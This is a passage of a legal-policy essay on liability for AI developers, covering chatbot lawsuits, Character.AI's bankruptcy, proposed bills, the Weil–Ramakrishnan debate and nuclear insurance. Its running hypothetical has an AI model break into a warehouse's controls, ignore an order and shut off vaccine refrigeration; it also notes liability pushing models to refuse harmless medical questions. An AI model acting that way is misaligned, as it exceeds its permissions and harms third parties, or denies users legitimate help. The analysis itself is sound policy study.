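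|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer was careless | It knew of the danger and had time to act |
| Failure to warn | It knew, or should have known, of a danger it did not mention | It knew |
| Strict liability for a design defect | The product was defective | The fault existed before release |
| Deceptive practices | Its public statements were misleading | Its own records contradicted them |
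| Punitive damages | It consciously ignored a serious danger | It saw the danger and released the product anyway |

Plaintiffs often bring several of these claims together, since nobody yet knows which ones courts will accept. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says produced sexualized images of her at other people's request. She did not sue the people who typed the prompts. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) lists strict liability, negligence, public nuisance and privacy violations among her claims.

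Warnings inside a company can affect a lawsuit even before anyone has examined the company's files. Garcia's claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies required her to show that Google actually knew of the danger. Conway let the claim proceed partly because Garcia had alleged that people at Google raised concerns about the technology before the founders left to start Character.AI.

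Test records can also help the defense. A developer that had looked hard for the refrigeration fault and found nothing could use its careful notes to show that it took reasonable care.

### Fear of a written result

Critics of fault-based liability worry that it discourages the testing that safety depends on. If a developer is liable for dangers it knew about, each bad test result gives a plaintiff a dated document showing what it knew. Destroying that document once a lawsuit looks likely can bring serious penalties, so it is safer for the developer never to create a document that a plaintiff could obtain. The developer can skip the test, report the result only by phone, or ask a lawyer to commission the test in the hope of keeping it confidential.

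This could trouble even a careful company. Suppose a developer runs 500 tests and records ten alarming results that turn out to mean nothing. After an accident, the plaintiff's lawyers need only one that resembles what happened, and a jury that knows about the accident may find it hard to believe that the result looked unimportant at the time.

The best evidence for this fear comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, insurers and technical investigators. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a report, or to leave out recommendations, because a plaintiff might obtain the report. Companies therefore learned less from their own breaches. The interviews show that the fear of lawsuits changes what experts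 write down, though not how often this happens or how many later attacks it allowed. Cybersecurity's experts and methods overlap with those of AI testing.

The usual reply is that a company cannot escape liability by staying ignorant. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, courts treat a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against asbestos manufacturers, holding them to an expert's knowledge of their field. The court said they had a duty to test their products and that the amount of research should match the danger.

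This reply is strong when everyone agrees on what a proper test is. A jury would probably side against a carmaker that never tested its brakes. But the plaintiff normally has to show that a reasonable test would have found the danger, and AI developers have few agreed standards for testing. The warehouse's expert could say that any competent developer would have tried industrial controls, while the developer's expert could say that nobody did so at the time. A developer that never looked for the fault is also much less likely to owe punitive damages than one that found it and ignored it. Negligence law therefore encourages developers to run the tests their competitors run much more than to invent new ones.

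### Protecting companies that examine themselves

Other fields have tried to reduce this fear in several ways, most directly through a privilege, which lets a company keep its self-criticism out of court. Most states protect hospitals' internal reviews of doctors' mistakes. Oregon gave companies a privilege for environmental audits in 1993, and more than 20 states followed with a privilege, immunity from penalties for self-reported violations, or both.

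In a 1998 evaluation, the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that the privilege laws changed how much companies audited or disclosed. This may be because many companies audited anyway to avoid fines and accidents. A privilege also keeps evidence from people who were injured. If it covered AI tests, a developer could see its model shut down refrigeration in 3 of 200 attempts, release the model, and withhold the result from the warehouse.

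The Environmental Protection Agency opposed such privileges and offered companies lower penalties instead. Under its Audit Policy, adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000, a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit can avoid the punitive part of the civil penalty. It has to report the violation within 21 days of discovering it, usually correct it within 60 days, and take steps to prevent another. If the company found the violation some other way, the reduction is 75%. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm and those the company discovered through monitoring that the law already required.

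Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to report their own violations under the policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action, or if they had immunity for what they disclosed. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that facilities that reported violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. But Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that most of the violations companies reported were minor, and that many concerned paperwork. Lower penalties can thus encourage disclosure, particularly when a company thinks the regulator might find the problem anyway, but they may be less effective at getting companies to report serious violations than minor ones.

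An AI regulator could copy this policy without weakening anybody's right to sue. A developer that reported the three shutdowns within 21 days and fixed the fault would owe the state no penalty, but the warehouse could still use the report in court if the repair failed. The policy would not reduce the fear of private lawsuits, though, and when the loss is $60 million, a lawsuit matters far more than a $1 million fine.

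American courts also restrict evidence of repairs made after an injury. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use such repairs to prove negligence or a defect, but can use them for other purposes, such as showing that a disputed fix was feasible. Legislators and judges hope that this encourages companies to fix things quickly, but hardly anyone has measured whether it does. California's Supreme Court doubted it in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), reasoning that a mass producer would fix a fault anyway to avoid more lawsuits. The court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases, so the Raines, who are suing in a California court, may be able to show a jury some of OpenAI's later changes.

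The rule protects a repair better than the test that led to it, because some federal appeals courts have held that it does not cover investigations after an accident. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. A plaintiff suing in federal court over the previous version might be unable to use the update as proof of a defect but could probably use the 77% figure. OpenAI would have avoided that risk by improving the model without publishing a comparison, but the public would have known less.

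### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Evidence does little to help plaintiffs if the defendant cannot pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

Lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. According to figures from the company's filings in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, while computing alone cost it $10 million a month in 2025. By August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023, but that valuation was not money victims could collect.

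Character.AI reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property, and the company planned an auction with that offer as the opening bid. Egypt Independent reports that Character.AI would shut down the platform if it could not complete a sale.

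Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company and makes the plaintiffs share what is left with its other creditors. Suppose the company owed ordinary creditors $50 million and had $20 million left for them, and the vaccine warehouse then won its full $60 million. Claims would total $110 million and creditors would get about 18 cents on the dollar, so the warehouse would receive about $10.9 million. Lawyers' fees and creditors entitled to be paid first would reduce this further. A buyer can often take over a bankrupt company's business free of most old claims, so the platform can keep operating while the people it injured recover only part of their losses.

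States are in a slightly better position, because they can still enforce safety and consumer laws against a bankrupt company, though they can't collect money damages. This helps explain why the attorneys general asked for conditions on the sale, since a condition on age checks can protect children even when a fine would go unpaid.

The lawsuits may have led Character.AI to protect its users better while it still had something to lose. After families sued, the company added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources, and in late 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its bots. It was also facing an inquiry by Senate Democrats, so the lawsuits may not have been the only cause. A company close to bankruptcy has much less reason to make such changes because of the judgment-proof problem.

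Character.AI's bankruptcy is better evidence about smaller companies that build products on AI models than about OpenAI or Google, at least for harms well short of a catastrophe. The largest frontier developers are in a very different financial position, and by 2026 Character.AI was adapting other companies' open models instead of building its own.

### Changing who can sue and for what

Legislators are trying to settle some questions that the chatbot suits raise. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls the choice between strict liability and negligence a core dispute. A cloud provider, a company that customized the agent, or the user who gave it a task may also be partly responsible.

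California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming its autonomy for harm. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that somebody else shares the blame, or that nobody could have foreseen what happened. A developer's own tests can affect the last argument. If a developer saw its model shut down refrigeration in a test, it would struggle to argue that a similar accident was unforeseeable, though a developer that never tested its model on industrial controls could still try.

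A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would go much further. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would settle whether AI is a product by treating it as one nationwide. Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, identifies four grounds for suing a developer under the bill: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express promise about the product, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* adds that a design claim could rest on the availability of a reasonable alternative design. If a developer compared two safeguards and released the model with the weaker one, its own results could be evidence that such an alternative was available.

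The bill would also count financial loss as harm, so it could cover the warehouse's owner even if the model had only tricked the owner out of money without spoiling the vaccines. Breaking a safety rule would make the product defective with respect to the danger the rule was meant to prevent, while following the rule would only be evidence in the developer's favor. Lanphear notes that the bill treats violations more harshly than the EU directive, which only presumes a defect after a violation. Lanphear thinks the bill is unlikely to pass as written.

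According to Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals could sue. The summary refers to harm to businesses but does not list them among those who can sue, so a company that owned the warehouse might have to rely on an attorney general.

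If the developer were insolvent, a deployer (a company that uses or operates the AI system) might have to pay in its place. In the vaccine case, the deployer could be the wholesaler, which would then have a reason to check, before using the developer's model, whether the developer could pay for an accident. The rule would have helped Character.AI's users less, because Character.AI ran its own app, so there was no separate deployer to sue.

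In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill concerns harm by AI agents and would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The warehouse is such a third party, since it never agreed to deal with the model that broke into its controls.

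The CLAIM Act would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). A separate bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make developers liable only if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the record of three shutdowns in 200 attempts could decide the vaccine case, because it would show that the developer knew its limits were inadequate. Under the CLAIM Act, the warehouse would not need to prove carelessness, though it is unclear whether developers would then test more freely.

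## Strict liability for AI catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make frontier developers pay for AI catastrophes however careful they had been. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published it in July as a model bill for any state to adopt. The bill bases accountability almost entirely on harm rather than compliance, because passing an audit would not reduce what a developer owed.

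### What the model bill covers

The bill declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer is strictly liable if its model causes:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The model bill would make the developer strictly liable for the $2 billion loss of vaccines. Illinois's SB 3444 used similar thresholds to grant immunity, and would have shielded the same developer from liability for that loss.

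The owner of a single warehouse that lost $60 million of vaccines would normally still have to prove negligence. But deaths, injuries and property damage can be counted together over twelve months, so strict liability would apply if one model caused seventeen such losses in that time. The first sixteen owners' right to compensation could therefore depend on whether a seventeenth loss occurred. The infrastructure test sets no minimum loss, so an owner whose warehouse held most of a state's vaccines might also qualify for strict liability.

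The bill applies to companies that have directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that develop, maintain or control a frontier model. It exempts deployers, cloud providers, users and universities, although they may still be liable under other laws.

If one frontier developer fine-tunes another's model, the two are jointly liable. Victims can collect full damages from either company, and the companies then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. If one could pay only $500 million of a $2 billion loss, the other would owe the remaining $1.5 billion. A developer would therefore have reason to care who builds on its model and whether they could pay for an accident.

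The bill also stops developers from using contracts to shift this liability to their customers or to force victims into arbitration. This ban is too broad. It voids any agreement that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify one, which, read literally, includes ordinary liability insurance. The drafters presumably wanted to protect small companies, not to leave victims without an insurer. An exception for insurance would fix this.

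Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can copy, change and run it. These developers would be strictly liable for five years after the release, but only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes. The foreseeability requirement brings back part of the negligence inquiry. If a test had shown the model attacking industrial controls, victims could use the result to prove that the catastrophe was foreseeable, which would give the developer some reason not to run the test.

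The bill doesn't require developers to test their models, keep records or report anything. It also doesn't cover near misses. If a model turned off the refrigeration at forty warehouses and the night staff turned it back on before anything spoiled, the bill would not require the developer to pay anything or report the incident.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who called SB 3444's approach indefensible, has argued for strict liability for several years. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. These activities are uncommon and can badly hurt other people even when everyone involved is careful.

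In a negligence case, the court usually asks which precaution the developer should have taken. Suppose the developer ran every test an expert could name, but its model still broke into a warehouse because of a tendency that nobody knew how to detect. Weil argues in a 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan quotes, that negligence "has no purchase" in such a case because there is no precaution the court can say the developer should have taken.

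Strict liability makes the developer pay for the risk that remains after every sensible precaution, so the developer also has to consider whether to build or release the model at all. In the original figures for the warehouse accident, a release costs the developer $1 million under negligence and $3.4 million under strict liability. A developer that would earn $2 million from the model would therefore release it under negligence but not under strict liability.

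Weil had a related criticism of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill would have required developers to put comprehensive safety and security protocols in place before training a model. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil called the bill's rules reasonable and supported penalties for breaking them, but objected that it tied liability to precautions rather than harm. A developer that followed all the rules and still caused a disaster would have owed nothing under the bill.

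The usual objection to strict liability is that it would slow innovation. Weil replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), a reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, rejects their view that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives.

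### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Even strict liability does little to deter a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such catastrophes. Weil proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal the same danger.

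Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains what these damages should reward. A developer that reduces the risk of a catastrophe should expect to pay less. One that merely makes small accidents rarer should not, unless it eliminates them. A simple formula has both properties:

*punitive damages = N × C ÷ T*

Here *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for, *C* is the victim's compensatory damages, and *T* is the total compensatory damages the developer could expect to pay for accidents that reveal the same danger.

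Suppose the developer has spent $1 million on care, leaving a 4% chance of the $60 million warehouse accident, so *T* is $2.4 million. The fault behind that accident also creates a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm, so *N* is $10 million. If the accident happens, the developer owes $250 million in punitive damages on top of the $60 million for the vaccines. The table shows how two repairs would change these figures.

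| What the developer does | Chance of the warehouse accident | Punitive damages if it happens | Expected punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 4% | $250 million | $10 million |
| Makes refrigeration accidents half as likely | 2% | $500 million | $10 million |
| Halves the risk of catastrophe | 4% | $125 million | $5 million |

The weakness is that a developer could eliminate the warehouse accident and owe nothing, while the risk of catastrophe stayed the same. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that liability could encourage companies to prevent these warning shots without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil would therefore give heavy weight to how closely the small harm is linked to the large one. Damages would be higher if the model ignored an order to leave the refrigeration alone than if it misread a thermometer.

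Estimating *N* is harder. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the punitive damages would be $250 billion. Juries often estimate a victim's losses but have no experience with estimates like this. The developer's own tests might be the best evidence, so a developer that carefully measured a high risk could owe more than one that left the jury to guess. A court could reduce this problem by assuming a high risk unless the developer had good evidence of a lower one.

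Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation, since courts normally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct. The Constitution also limits the size of these awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few awards far above nine times the compensatory damages would be valid. An award of $250 million is about four times the warehouse's loss, but an award of $250 billion is more than 4,000 times that loss. The proposal also wouldn't cover near misses in which nobody was harmed, because there would be no victim to bring a lawsuit.

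### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil's answer about innovation overlooks the benefits to people other than the developer. If a developer must pay for all the harm its model causes but can charge for only part of the benefit, strict liability can stop a release that would leave society better off.

The model in the earlier example earns its developer $2 million, and its total cost, including the remaining risk, is $3.4 million. Strict liability stops the release, which is the right result if nobody else benefits. But if other people gain $5 million that the developer cannot charge them for, the release is worth $3.6 million to society, and strict liability still stops it. Under a negligence rule, the developer releases the model in both cases. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on whether the benefits of AI that developers cannot charge for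 are larger than the harm that careful developers still cause, and nobody has measured this well.

Weil would keep strict liability and subsidize the kinds of AI development that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy for the whole company would not change how its model answers a particular question. Even a heavily subsidized developer would face less liability if its model refused to tell a user the safe dose of a common medicine. Only a subsidy for useful answers would correct this incentive to refuse, and it would be very hard to run.

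The model bill avoids part of this objection by applying only to catastrophes. But because it adds up deaths over twelve months, it could still cover an AI model that gives medical advice to hundreds of millions of people. Such a model might contribute to 100 deaths in a year while preventing thousands. Counting only deaths from a single event would avoid this problem, but it would also exclude a fault that killed people one at a time.

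Misuse raises a similar problem. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal cryptocurrency. Making the developer pay just because its model taught well seems wrong. Courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous goods, such as guns, strictly liable for what buyers do with them.

A narrower rule could cover only abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line consistently, because the ability to find flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders. Releasing a model with that ability might be justified if it helped defenders more, but under strict liability the developer would still pay for the damage from attacks.

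Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's claim that courts applying negligence law cannot question the decision to release a model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could similarly decide that releasing a model was negligent even if the developer had no way to make it safer. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behavior.

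This is a good answer only when the release was unreasonable. A developer whose release was reasonable still pays nothing for the resulting harm, so Weil's argument holds in those cases. The absence of the defense to date is also weak evidence, because few lawsuits over AI models have progressed far in court.

Weil also objects to negligence because of what the victim must prove. The warehouse has to show both that the developer tested too little and that better testing would have prevented the accident, by leading the developer to find the fault and either repair it or hold the model back. Ramakrishnan responds that courts often relax the second requirement when strict proof would be unfair. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court said that if carelessness made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, this is enough evidence that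 the carelessness caused it.

Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine to make carelessness easier to prove. If a model did something that would be a serious crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. Breaking into the warehouse's controls would probably qualify. A judge could go further and require the developer to prove it had been careful.

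This would answer much of the complaint about negligence in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the decisions about design, training and safety are hidden inside a few companies. Under the malfunction doctrine, the warehouse could get its case to a jury by proving the break-in and the loss. The developer would then have a strong reason to keep careful test records, whereas under the model bill those records would not reduce the compensation it owed.

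### What a developer gains by learning the truth

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless, so they no longer need a bad test result as evidence of carelessness. The developer also has a direct reason to test, because it will pay for harm from any danger it misses. Shavell analyzed this incentive in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), he found that strict liability leads companies to acquire the right amount of information and then take the right amount of care. Under negligence, the result depends on how the court sets the standard of care.

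With the original figures for the warehouse accident, spending nothing, $1 million or $3 million on care leaves a 10%, 4% or 2% chance of an accident. Suppose the developer doesn't know how much harm an accident would do. There is a 20% chance that its model is the dangerous kind, in which case an accident would do $260 million of harm, and an 80% chance that it is the mild kind, in which case an accident would do $10 million. The average is $60 million, so without a test the developer spends $1 million on care, and its total expected cost under strict liability is $3.4 million.

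A perfect test lets the developer match its care to the danger. If the model is dangerous, the developer spends $3 million on care and its total expected cost is $8.2 million. If the model is mild, the developer spends nothing on care and its expected cost is $1 million. Weighted by the probability of each result, these costs average $2.44 million, so the test is worth $960,000 to the developer. It is worth the same to society, because under strict liability the developer bears all the costs.

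Under negligence law, a developer that meets the standard of care owes no damages, so the test is valuable only if it changes how much the developer must spend.

| Rule | Most the developer would pay for the test |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | $960,000 |
| Negligence, with a $1 million standard for every model | Nothing |
| Negligence, with a standard based on what the developer knew | $400,000 |
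| Negligence, with a standard based on how dangerous the model really was | $2.4 million |

Under a uniform standard, the developer spends $1 million and owes nothing, whatever the test would have shown. If the standard depends on what the developer knew, an untested model still requires $1 million of care. A tested model requires $3 million if it is dangerous and nothing if it is mild, or $600,000 on average, so testing saves the developer $400,000. If the standard instead depends on how dangerous the model really was, a developer that hasn't tested must spend $3 million to avoid liability. It would then pay up to $2.4 million for a test worth only $960,000 to society.

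A court could treat failure to run a worthwhile test as negligence, but it would have to know what the test would have cost and what it was likely to show. Strict liability leaves that judgment to the developer, which is a major advantage when the best tests are new and few people outside the company understand them.

### Reasons to avoid or hide bad results

This calculation assumes that knowing about a danger does not itself increase what the developer owes. Ramakrishnan points out that even under strict liability, evidence of wrongdoing can lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. The model bill leaves other claims in place, so victims could also sue for negligence and use the developer's test results to seek punitive damages.

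If juries punished every developer that had known its model was dangerous, even one that had then spent the full $3 million on care, punitive damages of $240 million would wipe out the test's entire value to the developer in the example. A jury should not punish a developer that acted properly on what it found, and records of the repair would help persuade the jury. The fear of punitive damages is more justified for a developer that expects to find a fault it cannot afford to fix. Abolishing punitive damages would remove this fear, but Ramakrishnan warns that compensation alone can be too little to make companies careful.

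Strict liability also gives a developer more reason to hide evidence that its model caused the harm, since victims no longer have to prove much else. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing between publishing its model's weights and running the model on its own servers, where it can log what users do. After a cyberattack, the logs might show that the attacker had used the model. If the attacker had downloaded the weights instead, the victims might never be able to prove that the model was used.

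Strict liability can therefore encourage developers to publish model weights, which is the riskier kind of release. Under negligence the developer has the same incentive, but a jury might decide that publishing the weights was careless. The model bill worsens the problem by making developers that publish weights liable only for foreseeable harm, and only for five years. For models that run on a developer's servers, a legislature could require logs and presume that the model caused the harm if the developer had not kept them.

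Strict liability may also weaken reputational pressure on developers. A victim who doesn't need to prove carelessness has less reason to search the developer's files, so the public may learn less about how the company behaved. Ramakrishnan thinks this loss may be small, because plaintiffs who want punitive damages will still search those files. The complaints against OpenAI over rushed testing support this view.

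Requiring developers to publish their test results would inform the public but could discourage testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that companies learn less about their products if they must disclose whatever they find, because they can't withhold bad news. In their model, this problem disappears under strict liability. Customers who expect full compensation don't care how risky a product is, so bad news does not reduce sales.

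This suggests combining the model bill with a duty to publish test results, but that conclusion depends on customers being fully compensated, which is doubtful for AI because a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer. Bad results could also alarm regulators and investors, who are not part of the analysis.

Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, finds that strict liability can lead sellers to test too much or too little. A seller may do too much testing in secret so that it can withdraw or repair a harmful product before the public notices. It may also test too little because a whistleblower could leak a bad result. Secret testing by an AI developer would make its own model safer, but other companies whose models had the same fault would learn nothing from it.

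Insurance can also make ignorance more attractive. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company that dislikes risk may prefer not to know how dangerous its product is, because it can then buy insurance at a price based on the average danger, while a test might reveal that it should pay much more. In their model, avoiding that risk can outweigh the benefit of knowing how much care to take.

Ramakrishnan now holds that liability is not enough and that the law must require developers to investigate their risks. In a 2024 article for the *Wall Street Journal*, however, Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI and thought detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. Ramakrishnan writes in 2026 that these abilities are now appearing.

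Weil still wants liability to be the main tool. According to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by Weil in February, the plan combines strict liability with punitive damages and a requirement to carry more insurance as a model's abilities become more dangerous. An insurer that would have to pay for a catastrophe has a good reason to ask for the developer's test results before selling the policy.

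## Insurance requirements for nuclear power and AI

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a company unable to pay for all the harm it might do tends to spend too little on safety and may take on a risk it should have avoided. A utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the most it can lose is $100 million.

A company that could cause more harm than it can pay for also has little reason to buy insurance. If a company with $30,000 in assets could cause $100,000 of harm, 70% of its premium for full cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. This is the main argument for making insurance compulsory.

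### When compulsory insurance makes companies careful

Insurance replaces a rare loss too large for a company to pay with a yearly premium it can afford. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person's expected loss is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. If the insurer charges careful people less, this person also has a stronger reason to be careful, because cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves $500 instead of $100.

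This works only if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is and set the premium accordingly. In the original figures for the warehouse accident, spending $1 million on care cuts the chance of a $60 million loss from 10% to 4%. The table compares a developer's expected costs under strict liability.

| Developer's position | Cost if it spends nothing on care | Cost if it spends $1 million | What it chooses |
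|---|---|---|---|
| Has $10 million, no insurance | $1.0 million | $1.4 million | Nothing |
| Has $20 million, no insurance | $2.0 million | $1.8 million | $1 million |
| Full cover, premium depends on care | $6.0 million | $3.4 million | $1 million |
| Full cover, same premium for everyone | $6.0 million | $7.0 million | Nothing |

An insurer that cannot observe how careful developers are expects them to take no care and charges each one $6 million. The developer with $20 million would have been careful without insurance, because its own money was at stake. Once it has full cover at a fixed price, it gains nothing from being careful, so the insurance requirement makes an accident more likely. Shavell concludes that when insurers cannot observe care, it may be better to require companies to hold a minimum amount of their own assets. But an asset requirement would also exclude some companies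 that could easily pay a fair premium.

Even a fixed premium can discourage bad releases, though it does not make the remaining ones any safer. A developer that must pay $6 million before releasing a model will not release one that would earn it only $2 million.

Texas provides good evidence that an insurance requirement can work. In 2001 the state made oil and gas drillers buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that environmental outcomes improved substantially among small firms, which also cut production. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers and barely changed among large ones. Part of the improvement came from the drillers with the worst records leaving the market. Insurers could check those records before setting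 a premium, but a new AI model has no such record.

### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for a nuclear accident

The best-known American insurance requirement for catastrophes covers nuclear power. Utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now runs until the end of 2065.

The Act channels the cost of an accident to the reactor's operator. The operator's coverage also protects anyone else who is liable, such as the company that built the reactor, so victims do not have to work out which company can pay. After a serious enough accident, operators give up certain defenses, including that they were not at fault. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the result as strict liability.

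Operators must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each reactor site. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments are called retrospective premiums because owners owe them only after an accident. They could raise about $15 billion. If that is not enough, a court can add a 5% surcharge, which brings the total to just over $16 billion. These figures come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, last revised in July 2025.

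For example, if an accident caused $2 billion in damage, private insurers would pay $500 million and reactor owners would pay the other $1.5 billion, or about $15.8 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe $158 million even if all ten had run perfectly.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) says that owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full $158 million for each reactor would take more than six years. The industry owes nothing above the overall cap. Congress would have to approve further compensation, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

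No accident has yet done enough damage to the public to require the shared payments. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, out of the $140 million then available. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and more than 600 individuals and families later received compensation for lost wages. The scheme paid victims quickly after this fairly small accident, but nobody knows how well it would handle a large one.

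### Why reactor owners watch one another

Every owner may have to pay for an accident at another owner's plant, so each has a reason to care how the others run their reactors. But the direct financial incentive is weak. If a badly run plant has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole fund, the expected cost to every other owner is only about $16,000 a year per reactor, which would not pay for many inspections.

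Owners have much more to lose from the public's reaction to an accident. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged the reputation of the whole industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Later that year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and spread good practices. Congress had introduced the shared payments four years earlier, so the accident and the fear of tougher regulation probably did more to bring about INPO than the payments did.

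Insurance gives INPO some of its power. Operators must have $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to stabilize and clean up a damaged reactor. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its customers, sells this cover. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that the mutual's members must belong to INPO. A utility that left INPO to escape its inspections could therefore lose insurance it needs to operate.

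INPO also has influence over executives. A bad inspection report is much harder for them to hide when INPO can show it to the board, which can fire them. In one case, after a utility ignored its warnings, INPO took the unusual step of sending them to the company's board and the federal regulator. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Insurers sell nuclear liability cover through a pool called American Nuclear Insurers, whose engineers inspect and score each site. A poor score can raise the site's premium. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), these scores correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index that INPO usually keeps private. The insurers therefore seem to meet Shavell's condition at least partly. But the average premium for a site was only about $1.5 million in 2025, so the insurers' reports probably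 influence operators more than premiums do.

### The safety record and the cap

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that critical safety incidents at American reactors have fallen by more than a factor of ten while each plant's energy output has increased, and partly credits insurers. It is impossible to say how much insurers contributed, because operators also gained experience and federal regulators tightened their rules after Three Mile Island. Every commercial plant was under the same insurance scheme, so there are no uninsured plants for comparison.

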